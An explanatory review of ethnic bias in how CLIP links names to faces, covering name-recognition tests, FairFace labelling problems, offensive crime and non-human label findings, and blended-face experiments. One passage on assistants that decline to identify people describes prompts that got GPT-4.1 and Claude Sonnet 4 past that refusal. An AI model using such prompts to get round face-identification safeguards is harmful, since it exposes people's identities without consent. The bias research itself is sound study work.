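# Ethnic bias in how CLIP recognises and scores named public figures, and what it does to guided image generation

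## How CLIP compares a face with a name

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a neural network that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text. OpenAI introduced it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), and the name now also covers models that other groups have trained the same way. Because the text can be a person's name, CLIP can be used to roughly identify faces or to steer an image generator toward a named person. If CLIP links names to faces less reliably for public figures of some ethnic groups, both uses may also work less well for those groups.

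### Training on pictures and captions

CLIP has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a text encoder, which turns a text into an embedding of the same length. Nobody decides in advance what the individual numbers stand for. Training only pushes the embeddings of a picture and its own caption toward the same direction, and pushes the embeddings of mismatched pictures and captions apart.

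Radford and colleagues gathered 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the web. Their search queries included the names of Wikipedia articles, which is one way public figures entered the data. Training goes through the pairs in large batches. For a batch of B pairs, the program computes the similarity of every picture with every text, which gives a grid of B × B numbers. Only the B numbers on the diagonal belong to true pairs. The program converts each picture's row of similarities into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the true caption's probability as a penalty. It does the same for each column, to match each caption to its picture. *A Simple Zero-shot Prompt Weighting Technique to Improve Prompt Ensembling* (Allingham, Ren and colleagues, 2023) gives the total loss as the average of the two penalties. Each training step adjusts both encoders to reduce this loss.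 According to OpenAI's *CLIP* announcement, the model has to pick out a picture's true caption from 32,768 randomly sampled ones.

This procedure has no step for identifying people, and CLIP learns to link names with faces only because captions contain names. A random batch probably seldom contains two captions that differ only in which actor they name, so the encoders can often reduce the penalty by using coarser cues, such as the person's sex, apparent age or football shirt. How much the link between a name and a photograph depends on the face itself therefore has to be tested.

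### From similarity to a choice among names

The CLIP score of a picture and a text is the cosine similarity of their embedding vectors. To calculate it, one multiplies the two vectors number by number, adds up the products, and divides the sum by both vectors' lengths. The result lies between −1 and 1, and a higher score means a closer match.

To put a name to a face, a user writes each candidate name into a text such as "a photo of" followed by the name, and picks the text with the highest score. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP was not trained on that particular set of labels. The score depends on the whole text, including the words around the name. For one CLIP model, Allingham and colleagues report that accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of object photographs, rises from 64.18% with the bare label to 66.92% with "A photo of" in front of it.

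A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Radford and colleagues multiply the scores by a scale that training sets, with a cap at 100, and *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) gives the formula with the scale at that value. For candidate names with scores s₁ to sₙ:

probability of name k = exp(100 × sₖ) / [exp(100 × s₁) + … + exp(100 × sₙ)]

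With only two candidates this reduces to 1 / [1 + exp(−100 × lead)], where the lead is the right name's score minus the rival's. Suppose two photographs of two different people give these scores (the numbers are invented):

| | Score with own name | Score with rival name | Lead | Probability of own name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph A | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 99.9% |
| Photograph B | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 73% |

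A lead of 0.07 becomes 7 after scaling, so the odds in favour of the right name are exp(7) to 1, or about 1,097 to 1. Photograph B's lead of 0.01 becomes 1, which gives odds of about 2.7 to 1, so its identification is much weaker despite its higher raw score.

The difference grows with longer lists of names. If 99 wrong names all score 0.07 below the right one, the right name still gets about 92% of the probability. If they all score 0.01 below it, it gets less than 3%, although it still ranks first. Both cases count as correct when accuracy measures only whether the right name ranks first, but a slightly worse photograph could easily change the second result and probably wouldn't change the first.

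The softmax also has no "none of these" option. The probabilities add up to one over the names the user supplied, so a photograph of somebody who is not on the list is still matched to one of them, possibly with a very high probability. *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) notes more generally that a developer can define any class and CLIP will return some result.

### Why raw scores mislead

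Comparing ethnic groups by the average CLIP score between photographs and their subjects' names is not a sound way to measure bias, because some texts score high with almost any picture. When Allingham and colleagues ranked prompt templates by their highest scores, templates containing the word "person" came near the top for image collections whose labels had nothing to do with people. They attributed this partly to how often words occur in the training captions, and partly to common things in the test pictures that the labels don't cover.

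Their remedy is to score each text against a large number of unrelated pictures and subtract the average. The correlation between a word's frequency in a large web dataset and its average score was 0.09 before the correction and −0.03 afterwards. Even the first correlation is weak, so frequency explains very little of the variation between words, and the experiment used ordinary words, not personal names. But each text has its own baseline score, and that applies to names too. Work on correcting for this baseline continues. *CARPRT* (2026), which weights prompts separately for each label, performs well with or without the subtraction, while the earlier kind of weighting performs well only with it.

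Face-recognition models, which compare one face with another and use no text, also show ethnic bias. According to *Score Normalization for Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition* (2024), two photographs of the same African person usually get a lower similarity score than two photographs of the same White person. A single cut-off for "same person" therefore rejects more true matches for African people than for White people. Normalising scores by demographic group reduced the gap between groups in scores for pairs of different people, but widened it for true matches.

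As a simplification, a CLIP score is the sum of three parts, which depend on the picture, the text and the match between them. The lead compares two names on the same picture, so the picture's part cancels, which is the main reason to prefer the lead to the raw score as a measure of bias. The text's part differs between the two names and does not cancel, so a careful test would first subtract each name's average score over photographs of other people.

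The choice of competing names matters at least as much. If the correct name scores higher only than names of people of another sex or ethnic group, CLIP may be recognising the person's sex or ethnicity rather than the individual. Scoring higher than names of people of the same sex and ethnic group is harder, and is stronger evidence that CLIP recognises the individual.

### Recognition, scoring and likeness

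Public debate about face software has a history of confusing different tasks. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) describes press coverage of Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's study of commercial gender classifiers. Headlines said that facial recognition worked for White men, but the study had tested software that assigns a gender to one face, not software that decides whether two faces belong to the same person. CLIP's handling of named people raises three separate questions.

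Name recognition is the task of identifying the person in an image, as in the worked example. Whether CLIP succeeds depends on how far the correct name scores above rival names. In OpenAI's test of this task on celebrities, CLIP chose the right name out of 100 about 59% of the time.

Whether CLIP scores pictures of a person fairly matters wherever software uses the score itself, for instance to choose which pictures to keep. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), an audit of a web dataset, found that a CLIP-score filter most often discarded pictures of people whom software had classed as Asian, followed by those classed as White, Latino and Black. The filter did not have to name anyone. CLIP could pass every name test equally well for all groups and still produce gaps like these, because a filter compares each raw score with a fixed threshold and ignores how far the right name outscores the others.

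In CLIP guidance, software adjusts a generator step by step to raise the CLIP score between its image and a name. Whether the result is a likeness depends on CLIP and on which faces the generator can produce and how readily it produces them. Tests of generators that take a name as a prompt show how much the choice of generator can matter. *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) used a face-recognition model to measure how closely the faces from several such generators resembled a real photograph. For one celebrity's name, the Stable Diffusion XL models scored above 0.37 and the Flux models below 0.07. A failed portrait is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that CLIP does not recognise the face.

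The face-recognition scores used to measure likeness are also ethnically biased. Alper and colleagues asked people to rate the resemblance for 100 celebrities and compared the ratings with these scores. The correlation was 0.74 for White celebrities, 0.72 for Hispanic or Latino celebrities, 0.44 for Black celebrities and 0.36 for Asian celebrities. These figures are rough because the 100 celebrities were spread over several groups. Still, researchers who relied on the automatic score could mistake an error in the score for a failure of the generator, or miss a real failure. Alper and colleagues leave the question of whether generators memorise some groups' faces more than others' to future work.

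### What an ethnic group label records

All three questions require sorting people into groups, and that sorting is less reliable than it looks in tables of results. A common source of labels is *FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019), a dataset of 108,501 faces, mostly from the photo site Flickr, in seven groups: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. Three crowd workers judged each face, and if at least two agreed, their answer became the label. If all three differed, three more judged the face, and Kärkkäinen and Joo dropped it if those three could not agree either. Kärkkäinen and Joo then trained a model on these labels and rechecked by hand the faces where the model's answer differed from the label.

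A FairFace label therefore records how strangers perceived a face, which might differ from how the person identifies. The procedure also removes some of the faces that strangers find hard to classify, which probably makes the groups look more distinct than they are. Kärkkäinen and Joo left out Hawaiian and Pacific Islanders and Native Americans because they found too few examples. OpenAI used the categories for comparison with earlier work but called them "reductive". *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) still relies on FairFace but treats its labels as perceived race only.

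Race, ethnicity and nationality are different ways of dividing people. Kärkkäinen and Joo define race by physical traits and ethnicity by cultural similarity, so an Asian immigrant in Latin America can be ethnically Latino. They still treat Latino as a race, because they consider it something one can judge from the face. *Deep Architectures for Face Attributes* (2016) notes that ethnic groups may also be based on language, ancestry or religion. Nationality is a tie to a state. *Benchmarking Vision Language Models on German Factual Data* (2025) reports that models did on average 13% worse on German image content than on international content, but this gap relates to a country and can't be used to infer an ethnic gap.

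Datasets mix these categories. For *Racial Faces in-the-Wild*, a set of celebrity photographs, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2018) selected Asians and Indians by recorded nationality but Caucasians and Africans by the output of commercial face software. *VariFace* (2024) later tested race classifiers on that set. One classifier had two categories that did not match the set's four groups, "Latino Hispanic" and "Middle Eastern", so the researchers counted those predictions as "Indian".

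Even datasets with the same category names can differ in which faces they put in each category. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, trained one classifier on each of four face datasets, including FairFace, and had all four label the same faces. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. It averaged 0.78 for faces labelled Black and about 0.62 for faces labelled White. On small sets of 27 to 49 faces from particular ethnic groups, kappa was 0.96 for Koreans and 0.94 for Icelanders, but 0.58 for Ethiopians, 0.47 for Filipinos and 0.35 for the Baloch of western South Asia. Khan and Fu conclude that the categories partly encode stereotypes. When CLIP is tested on such a dataset, a result for "Asian" or "Black" faces may therefore hold mainly for people who fit the dataset's stereotype of the group.

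Public figures are in one respect easier to label, since much about them is on record. *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (2021) labelled celebrities separately for country of origin and skin type instead of combining the two in one race label. Alper and colleagues had an AI model with web search assign race from what is publicly known, and found 99 of 100 checked labels correct. But 938 of their 1,269 people were White and only 73 were Black, so finer divisions would soon have left groups with almost nobody in them. Another option is to use people's own descriptions of themselves. According to the Census Bureau's *Updates to Race/Ethnicity Standards for Our Nation*, the current US federal standard encourages people to choose as many categories as apply, but a dataset with one label per person cannot record more than one choice.

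How to group people in a test of CLIP depends on the suspected cause of its errors. Perceived race is a reasonable choice if CLIP confuses faces that it encodes similarly. If the errors arise because English-language captions seldom mention certain people, nationality or language may predict them better.

No published study appears to have measured how accurately CLIP names public figures of each ethnic group. The existing evidence is indirect and comes from name tests that don't break results down by ethnicity, tests on faces labelled by ethnicity but not by name, audits of training data, and experiments with image generators. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledged that the celebrity photographs in their name test skewed toward lighter skin and that they could not control for race.

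## Tests of whether CLIP can name public figures

### The CelebA name test

Agarwal and colleagues tested four CLIP models on about 8,000 pictures from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. Each model had to choose the person's name from lists of 100, 1,000 and 2,000 celebrities. The table shows the percentage of pictures for which each model ranked the right name first. ViT and RN are two designs of image encoder, and the RN models grow in size from x4 to x64.

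| CLIP model | 100 names | 1,000 names | 2,000 names |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 59.2 | 43.3 | 42.2 |
| RN50x64 | 56.4 | 39.5 | 38.4 |
| RN50x16 | 52.7 | 37.4 | 36.3 |
| RN50x4 | 52.8 | 38.1 | 37.3 |
| Random guessing | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The best model's accuracy fell 15.9 points when the list grew from 100 to 1,000 names, but only another 1.1 when it doubled to 2,000. At the earlier rate per doubling, the last step would have lowered accuracy by nearly 5 points. CLIP probably links name and face firmly in about two pictures in five, and longer lists hardly affect those. The other correct answers on the short list may depend a good deal on coarse cues, since a model that can tell sex, age and apparent ethnicity can rule out most of 100 names without recognising anyone.

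The ethnic makeup of the list of names complicates any comparison between groups. Suppose that only two of the 100 names belong to East Asian women. CLIP could name either of them correctly half the time just by recognising that the face is an East Asian woman's and guessing between the two names, whereas thirty other names might fit a White actress equally well. A mostly White list would then make CLIP look better at naming East Asian women than it is.

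An average can also hide a gap in the other direction. If a tenth of the pictures showed one group and CLIP named only 30% of those correctly, 62.4% accuracy on the rest would still produce the overall 59.2%. Agarwal and colleagues did not report accuracy by ethnic group, so their figures are compatible with a large gap or none.

### The identity inference test

Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022), in *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, built a more elaborate name test for a different purpose, which was to find out whether a model's training data included a particular person. They reasoned that CLIP can reliably put the right name to a face only if training paired the two. The test goes as follows:

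1. The tester collects photographs of one person (up to 30 in these experiments) and a list of 1,000 candidate names that includes the person's own.
2. The tester inserts every name into 21 text templates, such as "a photo of X", "actor X" and "X at a gala".
3. For each photograph and each template, CLIP picks the name with the highest score.
4. For each template, the name that wins on the most photographs becomes the answer.
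5. If at least one of the 21 answers is right, the tester concludes that the training data included the person.

Let zₙ be the answer for template n and z the real name. The score S is the number of templates for which zₙ = z, and the test is positive when S ≥ 1. A tester can reduce false positives by requiring a higher S.

For their first experiment, Hintersdorf and colleagues needed people who were in the training data and people who were not. They searched the captions of LAION-400M, a dataset of 400 million captioned web pictures, for the names of 507 actors and found all of them. They then searched for 18 European actors who seemed unlikely to appear on English-language websites, and found 10. Dropping everyone with 300 or more appearances left 144 people in the dataset and 8 outside it.

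The test covered three CLIP models that the OpenCLIP project had trained on this dataset. With 30 photographs per person, it correctly detected more than 69% of the 144 people for every model, and the largest model did best. It raised no false alarms for the other eight people, but with so few, even a test with a true false-alarm rate of 30% would raise none about one time in 17.

In the second experiment, the researchers controlled the training data. They started from Conceptual Captions, a set of 2.8 million captioned pictures whose makers had replaced names with words such as "actor". They added named photographs of 100 celebrities, left out another 100, and trained 18 models from scratch. The models differed in design and in how many photographs of each added person they received: 1, 5, 10, 25, 50 or 75. With 75 photographs per person, the test detected over 95% of the added people and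 raised false alarms for fewer than 2% of those left out. With 10, it detected about two-thirds of the added people. With only one, one of the models named 24.9% of the added people.

For the largest LAION model, 25 to 50 appearances were enough to detect about three in five people. LAION-400M is more than 140 times the size of Conceptual Captions, but reaching a similar detection rate took only a few times as many photographs of each person. The number of named photographs therefore seems to matter more than their share of the data, although the models also differed in other ways.

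The second experiment is good evidence that captioned photographs cause name recognition, because the researchers set the number of photographs themselves. It suggests that ethnic bias could arise simply because fewer captioned photographs exist of some groups' public figures, so CLIP recognises them less often. CLIP might also need more photographs per person for some groups than for others, but Hintersdorf and colleagues did not split their results by ethnic group, so the results don't show whether it does.

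The list of names would also need to change if the test were reused to study ethnic bias. Hintersdorf and colleagues generated the wrong names from the most common first names and surnames in the United States. A Korean actor's name would stand out on such a list, and CLIP could pick it because both the face and the name seem Korean. Voting over many photographs would not remove this error, because they all show the same face and a name that merely fits the person's apparent ethnicity could win every time. The researchers' calculation overlooks this when it multiplies a one-in-1,000 chance of a lucky guess over the photographs, which makes a false alarm look almost impossible. The results for the eight European outsiders don't rule the error out, since their faces probably suited many of the American names about as well as their own. In their general description of the method, the researchers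 do suggest using candidate names that are culturally similar to the real one, which would largely fix the problem.

A follow-up, *Membership Inference for Contrastive Pre-training Models with Text-only PII Queries* (2026), calls audits of public models such as LAION-trained CLIP unreliable because nobody can be certain who is in such large and poorly indexed datasets. This objection is serious for someone trying to prove that a company used their photographs, but it matters less here because testing whether CLIP names a person correctly doesn't require knowing where it learned the name.

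### Matching faces without names

CLIP can fail to name somebody because its image encoder does not distinguish the face from similar ones, or because its text encoder has not tied the name to that face. Bhat and Jain (2023), in *Face Recognition in the age of CLIP & Billion image datasets*, tested the image encoder alone. For each of the 202,599 pictures in CelebA, which show 10,177 people, they found the other picture with the nearest embedding. With the CLIP model ViT-L/14, the nearest picture showed the same person 80.95% of the time. An ordinary face-recognition package reached 87.61%, and two larger CLIP models did worse than ViT-L/14.

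In the name test, a model of the same design chose the right name from 2,000 for only 42.2% of pictures. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because CelebA has about 20 pictures per person and a match needs only one very similar picture, perhaps from the same event and with the same clothes. Still, the difference suggests that the image encoder distinguishes many celebrities whom CLIP cannot name.

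A much smaller experiment in *CLIP Unreasonable Potential in Single-Shot Face Recognition* (Luu, 2024) supports the same conclusion. Luu photographed ten volunteers about 30 times each and trained CLIP's text encoder on their names, leaving the image encoder unchanged. In a live trial with the ten volunteers and two strangers, the system responded correctly to nine of the twelve. The image embeddings therefore already contained enough information to tell most of these people apart, although none of them was famous. Luu also found that the embeddings of different faces had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and attributed much of the remaining error to this similarity.

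If CLIP embeds faces from some ethnic groups closer together than faces from others, more training on names would only partly help the groups whose faces are closer together. Neither Luu nor Bhat and Jain reported results by ethnic group.

### Fame and familiar photographs

Flores's *The P-FI Benchmark* tests models on 845 portraits of people at different levels of prominence: 636 of US politicians in office in the summer of 2022, 109 of actors and 100 of athletes. Flores tested names only for the politicians. For actors and athletes, the models only had to recognise that the picture showed a person, an actor or athlete, or a player of a particular sport.

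Each model matched names with portraits separately for the 100 senators, for 436 members of the House of Representatives and for the mayors of the 100 largest cities. Flores had the models choose a name for each portrait and a portrait for each name, and the table gives the two results as a range. The figures are apparently the average probability of the right match, because the percentage of 100 senators matched correctly would be a whole number, and Flores reports values such as 85.37%.

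| Model | Senators | House members | Mayors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 85% | 28–31% | 25–26% |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 94–95% | 40–43% | 33–34% |
| OpenAI RN50x64 | 93% | 44–49% | 38–39% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 99% | 50–52% | 38–42% |

The lists of names for senators and mayors were equally long, so the number of rival names can't explain a gap of more than 50 points. House members had over four times as many rival names as mayors, yet every model in the table scored higher on House members. The most likely explanation is that nationally famous politicians appear in more captioned photographs. Timing may also have contributed, because OpenAI released CLIP in early 2021 and some of these politicians took office later. But the OpenCLIP model, which was trained on a later dataset of two billion image-text pairs, was hardly better on mayors.

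Flores recorded the politicians' gender and party but not their ethnicity. The fame effect is so large that a fair comparison of ethnic groups has to match people on fame. Otherwise, it might compare one group's senators with another group's mayors. Alper and colleagues built a dataset of public figures for testing image generators, and it includes Wikipedia page views that could be used for this matching. However, they did not release their race labels, so anyone comparing ethnic groups would have to label the people again.

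Flores took the politicians' pictures from Wikipedia, and most are official portraits. The training data may well contain the same files with the names beside them. As Flores mentions, the senators' high scores could therefore also come from CLIP matching a familiar picture instead of recognising a face.

Bao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Mandela-Bench*, tested multimodal language models, which combine an image encoder with a language model and answer in words. They replaced a public figure's face with a synthetic one in 132 well-known photographs and asked who was in the picture. Models still named the original person in up to 72.7% of answers. The rate for Kimi-K3 was 62.1%. Even where Kimi-K3 rejected the new face when shown it alone, it judged the full edited photograph authentic 63.6% of the time. CLIP was not among the 36 models tested, but its image encoder also processes the whole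 picture, including details such as a podium, a flag or a film costume. A correct name for an uncropped photograph is therefore weaker evidence of face recognition than it looks. If one group's public figures appear in more iconic photographs than another's, this alone could produce a gap in name accuracy.

### Comparisons by nationality and region

The largest published comparison between groups is by nationality. *Benchmarking Vision Language Models on German Factual Data* tested multimodal language models on 153 pictures of German celebrities, such as the singer Helene Fischer and the footballer Toni Kroos, and on 99 pictures of American or internationally known ones. The best model named at most 18% of the Germans and up to 93% of the others. Phi-3.5-vision and Molmo, which use a CLIP image encoder, named fewer than 5% of the Germans and between 59% and 69% of the others. Models built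 on SigLIP, a similar model from Google, named 0% to 11% of the Germans and 24% to 79% of the others. The gap was similar whether the questions were in German or English.

The researchers did not match the two groups on fame. They admit that they included some lesser-known Germans whom even German citizens might not recognise, and they had no human baseline to check this. How much of the gap would remain between equally famous people is therefore unknown. There is still reason for caution in interpreting such gaps, because many of the celebrities in both groups would probably be labelled White in a dataset such as FairFace, and a gap this large can evidently arise without much difference in ethnicity.

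*Benchmarking Large and Small MLLMs* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to an ethnic comparison, but it covers only 15 celebrities. LLaVA-NeXT, a tested model that uses a CLIP image encoder, named five of the nine Western celebrities and none of the Asian ones. It recognised Steve Jobs, for example, but not the Korean singer IU. If the other six people were all Asian and origin made no difference, all five successes would fall among the Western celebrities about 4% of the time. This suggests that origin may matter, but again nobody matched the two groups on fame, and one more success could change the conclusion.

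A model's wrong answers may be as informative as its accuracy. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports a pilot in which the multimodal model InternVL3.5 failed to recognise most celebrities. The 14-billion-parameter version named Barack Obama and Donald Trump correctly in all four of their pictures. It named Cristiano Ronaldo correctly in one picture, called him Paul Walker, an American actor, in another, and gave no name for the other two. For four pictures of Bruce Lee it answered Hu Ge, Tony Leung (twice) and Lee Min-ho, all East Asian actors. It seems to have picked up Lee's apparent ethnicity and perhaps his profession, but not who he was, though four photographs of one man cannot establish a pattern.

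Apart from these small or indirect comparisons, no published test of CLIP, SigLIP or current multimodal assistants appears to break down naming accuracy by ethnic group.

### Assistants that decline to name people

LLaVA-NeXT did best in the test by Feng and colleagues, with five correct answers out of 15. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a much stronger model on most of their other tasks, named nobody and in some answers stated that it could not identify the person. Microsoft's Phi-3-Vision did little better than GPT-4o, because a company policy blocked human faces. A weaker model's higher score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it knows more celebrities.

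In July 2023, Biometric Update reported a statement by OpenAI's Sandhini Agarwal, first author of the CelebA name test, that the company's image-reading model could identify public figures, such as people with a Wikipedia page. OpenAI chose to suppress this ability. Its *GPTV System Card* describes a service for blind users that explains pictures without naming the people in them, and OpenAI's hope of one day offering names while addressing concerns about privacy and bias. OpenAI tested the suppression on CelebA, photographs of members of Congress and pictures of its own employees, and reported that it could steer the model to refuse requests to identify people more than 98% of the time. The Decoder reported in 2023 that Google's chatbot Bard also declined to comment on pictures of people, famous or not.

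By July 2025 the companies had diverged on whether their models would name public figures in photographs. Given a photograph of Barack Obama from his 2008 campaign, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen 2.5-VL named him, while GPT-4.1 refused and Claude Sonnet 4 only described the scene. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 also named him when the instructions gave permission and required the answer to begin with "The people in the image are", so their earlier answers did not show whether they could identify him.

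Refusals make accuracy figures for assistants hard to interpret. Counting them as errors mixes company policy with recognition, while excluding them limits the result to people for whom the assistant gave a name. Refusal rates may also vary between ethnic groups, but none of these tests measured this. Prompts that get around refusals are only a partial solution, since they may work for some people and not others, or stop working after an update.

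Newer models still refuse to name people in pictures, though some refuse more than others. In 2026 Bao and colleagues used Kimi-K3 to name public figures from portraits with no surrounding scene, and included only people it could identify. CLIP's released versions return a score for any picture and any name, so outside researchers can test them on public figures of every ethnic group without being blocked by a company's policy.

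## Tests of how CLIP treats faces from different ethnic groups

Most researchers who have compared how CLIP treats ethnic groups used faces of unnamed people. CLIP had to match each face with a word such as "White", "criminal" or "American". The results are broken down by group, unlike those of the name tests.

### Race labels on FairFace

When OpenAI released CLIP in 2021, its researchers had the model assign race labels to FairFace photographs by zero-shot classification. *Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI* (Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan, 2022) notes that CLIP gave the White label to only 58.3% of the people whom FairFace's crowd workers had labelled White, but agreed with the workers' labels for 91.3% of people in the other six groups.

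The second figure may overstate CLIP's accuracy. OpenAI compared the model with FairFace's own classifier, which distinguished only White from non-White faces. If OpenAI scored CLIP in the same way, an Indian face that CLIP labelled Latino counted as correct, and the 91.3% would not show that CLIP can tell the six non-White groups apart. The results would then mean that CLIP put the boundary between White and non-White in the wrong place, labelling 41.7% of White faces as non-White and 8.7% of non-White faces as White.

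OpenAI also used FairFace's labels to train a simple classifier on CLIP's image embeddings. It classified 93.4% of White faces and 92.8% of the others correctly. The image embeddings therefore contained nearly all the information the task required, and most of zero-shot CLIP's error came from using a word's embedding to separate the faces. The comparison is a little unfair to zero-shot CLIP, because the trained classifier could learn how FairFace's crowd workers tended to label borderline faces.

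Zero-shot CLIP told men from women about equally well in every group. Its accuracy ranged from 95.9% for White faces to 98.0% for Indian and Middle Eastern faces, so White faces were not generally hard for it to classify.

### Crime-related and non-human labels

Agarwal and colleagues gave the ViT-L/14 model 10,000 FairFace pictures and a list of 21 labels. Fourteen of these combined a FairFace group with a sex. The others were three crime-related labels ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person") and four non-human ones ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan"). The table shows the percentage of each group's pictures that received a crime-related or non-human label.

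| FairFace group | Crime-related | Non-human |
|---|---|---|
| White | 24.9 | 5.5 |
| Indian | 24.4 | 7.6 |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7 | 2.0 |
| Black | 16.4 | 14.4 |
| Latino | 10.8 | 3.7 |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| East Asian | 1.3 | 0.0 |

CLIP gave Black faces a non-human label almost twice as often as faces from any other group, which repeats an old racist insult. More surprisingly, White faces had the highest rate of crime-related labels.

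Part of the explanation may be that CLIP seldom links White faces with the word "White". *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022) reports a test in which CLIP chose between "a photo of a person" and labels that named a race or ethnicity. CLIP chose the plain "person" for 47.9% of White people, but for 5.0% or less of Black, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Indian and Latino people. English captions probably mention race less often when the person is White. If CLIP links White faces only weakly with "White", then in the test by Agarwal and colleagues it would be more likely to choose "suspicious person" over "White man" for a White face than over "East Asian man" for an East Asian face. This doesn't explain why Indian faces, which also seldom matched the plain "person", had a crime-related rate almost as high as that of White faces, or why Black faces received non-human labels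 more often than White faces did.

Adding "child" to the list of labels reduced the share of people aged 10 to 19 who received a crime-related or non-human label from 29.5% to 14.7%. The share for people in their thirties barely changed, from 13.9% to 13.4%. Agarwal and colleagues reported this change only by age, so it is unclear whether it narrowed the gaps between ethnic groups.

Later CLIP models still had this problem. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) describes a test in which open CLIP models could label a face "human being" or choose from a set of degrading labels. A model trained on 400 million image-text pairs ranked "criminal" first for 21.2% of Black women's faces, and a model trained on two billion did so for 41.3%. For Black men, the average probability of "criminal" rose from 0.22 to 0.65.

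The faces in that test came from the Chicago Face Database, which contains uniform portraits of 597 volunteers who identified themselves as Asian, Black, Latino/a or White. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses the same database instead of FairFace, because FairFace's photographs vary so much and strangers chose its labels.

CLIP can also search a collection of pictures by ranking them on how well they score with one text. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used four CLIP-based models to search FairFace with 374 words. A search for "terrorist" returned mostly Middle Eastern men. The OpenCLIP model linked "homemaker" with Indian women far more than with women of other groups. Adjusting a model to reduce gender bias sometimes made its racial bias worse.

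When CLIP searches a photo archive for a politician's name, its ranking of the pictures depends partly on each picture's own baseline score. This baseline cancels out in a name test, so a fair result in that test would not guarantee a fair search.

### Faces blended from two groups

Under the "one-drop rule", Americans long classed anyone with known Black ancestry as Black. Social scientists use the term hypodescent for the general habit of assigning people of mixed ancestry to the less advantaged group. Psychologists have observed it in volunteers who classify blended faces, and Wolfe and colleagues adapted their method to the CLIP model ViT-B/32:

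1. They paired a portrait of an Asian, Black or Latino/a volunteer from the Chicago Face Database with a portrait of a White volunteer of the same sex.
2. For each portrait, they found a latent code from which the face generator StyleGAN2-ADA could reproduce it.
3. They moved from the first code to the second in 20 equal steps, which gave a series of 21 faces.
4. They recorded whether each face scored higher with, for example, "a photo of a Black person" or "a photo of a White person".

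They made 1,000 series for each of six combinations, or 126,000 pictures in all. The table shows how often CLIP preferred the minority label when the minority portrait made up 75%, 50% and 25% of the blend.

| Series | 75% | 50% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian–White women | 98.6 | 89.1 | 52.7 |
| Latina–White women | 92.2 | 75.8 | 50.3 |
| Black–White women | 97.6 | 69.7 | 18.6 |
| Black–White men | 96.5 | 53.8 | 10.8 |
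| Asian–White men | 84.4 | 47.2 | 11.1 |
| Latino–White men | 77.4 | 45.2 | 19.9 |

CLIP clearly favoured the minority label for women at the midpoint. For men, the preference was slight in the Black–White series and absent in the other two. Psychologists had found that people, by contrast, apply hypodescent more strongly to men. Wolfe and colleagues suggest that captions describe women's looks more often than men's, which could make CLIP more sensitive to visible signs of ethnicity in women.

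Along each series, CLIP's score for the White label hardly changed, with a standard deviation of 0.007 to 0.010, compared with 0.013 to 0.028 for the minority labels. It also rose and fell with the score for "a photo of a person". The correlation was 0.60 to 0.82, while the minority labels' correlation with "person" never exceeded 0.40. CLIP thus seems to classify a face as White mainly when no other label fits it well, which agrees with the results on the plain "person" label.

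Wolfe and colleagues also tried the label "mixed race" on the Black–White male series. On average, CLIP preferred it for the blended faces. The label's score should have peaked at the midpoint if CLIP detected a mixture, but instead it was higher for faces close to the Black portrait and lower for those close to the White one, much like a milder version of the label "Black".

A further measurement concerned pleasant and unpleasant associations. For each face, Wolfe and colleagues calculated:

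unpleasantness = (average score with 25 unpleasant words − average score with 25 pleasant words) / standard deviation of all 50 scores

The unpleasant words included "grief" and "disaster", and the pleasant ones included "love" and "peace". The more strongly a face matched the Black label, the more unpleasant its associations tended to be, with a correlation of 0.48 for men and 0.41 for women. The correlation was negative for the Asian label (−0.43 for men and −0.22 for women) and close to zero for the Latino/a label.

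The midpoint results are weaker evidence of a rule about mixed ancestry than they appear. A face generated halfway between two latent codes may not look halfway between two people, and Wolfe and colleagues mention that the generator may lighten skin. The two texts may also have different baseline scores. If "a photo of an Asian person" scores slightly higher than the White text with almost any woman's face, CLIP will switch to the White label late in the series even if it doesn't treat blended faces differently. Wolfe and colleagues tested one model with one wording, and they expect other wordings to change the associations.

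### "American" and White

*American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022) tested CLIP and two related models, SLIP and BLIP, on the Chicago portraits. Portraits of White volunteers matched in-group words such as "we" and "our" more closely than portraits of Asian, Black or Latina/o volunteers did. The average match for White volunteers was more than 0.4 standard deviations higher than for Asian volunteers.

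The bias was much more obvious when a model had to answer a question directly. According to the summary in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), a model that answers questions about pictures identified 97% of the White volunteers as American but only 3% of the Asian ones. Real differences in nationality probably explain little of this gap, because the database's makers recruited their volunteers in the United States. An image generator given the text "an American person" also lightened the skin of people from every group.

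This association could affect a name test through the words around the name. "American actor" followed by a name might score lower with photographs of an Asian American than with those of a White American. The effect would probably be smaller on a choice among names than on a filter with a fixed threshold, because every candidate text would contain the same two words.

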